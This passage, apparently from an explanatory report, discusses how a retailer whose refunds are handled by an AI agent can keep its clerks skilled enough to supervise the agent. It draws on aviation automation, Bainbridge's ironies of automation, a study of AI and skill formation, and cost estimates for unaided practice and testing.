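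Knowledge of the subject seems to help more than knowledge of programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified successes 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs. Most of the gain from subject knowledge comes from reaching a working level. On this evidence, the retailer needs supervisors who understand refunds, but it may not need ten experts.

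Claude rated both the user's knowledge and the outcome, so a smooth session may have made its user look more knowledgeable. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value, which helps but can't rule this out. The study also measured whether people got what they wanted, and a user can be satisfied with work that contains a hidden error. Catching an agent's mistakes may take more expertise than getting it to finish a task, as the experiment with hidden code defects suggested (see "Making human review catch errors").

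### What airlines do

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. In 2009, an Air France airliner lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched itself off. The copilots had no training in manual flying at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow, after its analysis of flight data showed an increase in manual-handling errors. The advice was not binding, but US rules do require airline pilots to practice flying by hand in a simulator for situations such as unreliable airspeed readings.

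Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane fairly well, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with tasks that required thinking, such as tracking the plane's position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Office workers' skills could weaken in the same way when AI does the work, since nearly all of those skills lie in thinking.

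### Five ways to keep in practice

| Method | At the retailer | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | Each clerk handles some refunds from start to finish | It uses real claims and gives real feedback | Most claims are easy |
| Simulated failures | The team works for a morning without the agent and gets some unusual claims | People can practice rare events | Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't imagined |
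| Unaided tests | Clerks decide old claims whose correct answers the firm knows | The firm learns whether skills have faded | A test gives little practice |
| Rotation | Clerks take turns at disputed claims, reviews and phone calls | More people can cover for an absence | Each person gets less practice at each job |
| Answering first | A clerk records her decision before she sees the agent's | It combines practice with a check on the agent | It takes as long as working without the agent |

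Most of the support for these methods comes from reasoning and from practice in plants and cockpits, so a firm should treat its own choice of method as a trial. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, with simulator practice as the alternative. Some operators may welcome the manual work. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

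To simulate a failure, the retailer could take the agent offline for a morning and tell the clerks that the courier's tracking system is also down. The clerks would have to work out what to do, as they would in a real emergency. Bainbridge points out that it is odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. But she advises against deliberately making the machine fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The retailer should therefore announce its exercises, though it need not reveal the exact problems in them.

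The retailer should run its first unaided test now, while the clerks still remember the work, so that it has the baseline the accounting firm lacked. Twice a year, ten clerks could each decide 20 old routine claims. At their usual error rate of 3 percent, they would make about six errors in the 200 claims in each test. Chance alone would produce 12 or more errors only about one time in 50, so it would be a poor explanation for a result that high. Twenty claims are too few to judge any one clerk.

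### What practice costs

Suppose the retailer gives 5 percent of routine refunds back to its clerks. That is 500 a month, or 50 for each of the ten. A refund costs $5.80 in a clerk's hands and $1.50 in the agent's, including errors:

extra cost = 500 × ($5.80 − $1.50) = $2,150 a month

Of this, $1,850 is for handling and $300 is for the five additional errors the clerks would make. The total is 5 percent of the $43,000 the agent saves each month. Each clerk spends a little over eight hours a month on the practice.

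The main reason to pay that cost is that clerks have to judge the agent's work, and someone who can't work out a refund herself can't tell whether the agent's figure is right. Faster work during stoppages wouldn't justify the cost on its own. If clerks who are out of practice took twice as long, a full day without the agent would need about 56 extra hours of work, or roughly $1,300. The agent would have to be down for more than a day and a half every month before those savings covered the cost of practice.

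The retailer can recover some of the cost by having the agent prepare its own answers to the same 500 claims, at 30 cents each. The clerk decides first, and a program compares the two answers. If the claims are a random sample, this could replace the 2 percent check described in "Monitoring agents at work and stopping them", which costs $240 a month. The retailer would also find a new fault after about 20 wrong answers on average instead of 50, provided someone looks into the disagreements.

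Random claims give little practice with difficult ones, though. Among her 50 refunds, a clerk would see about five with discount codes and only one that the agent would get wrong. The retailer could add a few difficult old claims each month and show clerks the correct answers afterward.

The less often a decision comes up, the larger the share of cases people need to handle by hand. If the agent takes over changes of payout account, keeping 5 percent of the 200 monthly cases for the clerks would give each of them one a month, and keeping a quarter would give each of them five. If the agent is as accurate as the clerks by then, having them handle those 50 cases would cost only $185 a month more than leaving the cases to the agent.

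The Polish doctors had far more unaided practice than any of this, and their detection rate still fell. So the retailer should watch the results of its unaided tests instead of assuming that 50 refunds a month is enough practice.

### Where future supervisors will come from

Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of the early 1980s depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators couldn't be expected to have the same skills. The retailer will face this problem within a decade. If 15 percent of its clerks leave each year, only about two of the ten will still be there by then. The rest will have joined after the agent took over the work that used to teach beginners.

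AI help can also slow a beginner's learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomized experiment on software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers. Some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, while the others coded by hand. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

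The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it 67 percent. The largest gap was in questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor needs most. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted people by how they had used the AI:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
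|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

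These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may just have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the task, so it can't show what anyone remembered a month later. The experiment's evidence that beginners who use AI learn less on average is stronger than its evidence for any particular way of using it. Still, the retailer could easily have new clerks ask the agent to explain the returns policy and then work out the refund themselves.

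Some firms may be hiring fewer beginners. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported no widespread loss of jobs to AI, but found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent below that of their peers.

Economists dispute the cause. Hiring of young workers in these occupations began to weaken in late 2022, when interest rates were rising fast, technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring and few firms made much use of AI. In the study's first version, from 2025, the researchers compared workers within the same firms, and the gap remained. This makes it less likely that general trouble at certain firms explains the gap, but a firm short of money may cut junior hiring first whether or not it uses AI.

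If interest rates are responsible, hiring may recover when they fall, but a gap caused by AI may well grow. Either way, people who don't get junior jobs in 2026 won't be experienced supervisors in 2036 unless a firm trains them later.

The retailer's 50 refunds a month are meant to keep a trained clerk in practice, but they would do little to train a new clerk, who would need 20 months to handle as many as her predecessors did in one. The retailer could instead give each new clerk 1,000 routine refunds to process by hand in her first few months. She could then move on to difficult claims, recording her own decision before she sees the agent's, and start approving the agent's work only after she passes a test without the agent's help.

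Having a new clerk handle those 1,000 refunds would cost $4,300 more than leaving them to the agent, if she were as fast and accurate as an experienced clerk. A beginner will be slower and make more mistakes, so the real cost will be higher. Once trained, she may also leave for a competitor that paid for none of her training, which gives every firm a reason to leave the training to others. But training one or two new clerks a year would cost the retailer roughly $6,500, less than the agent saves in a week.
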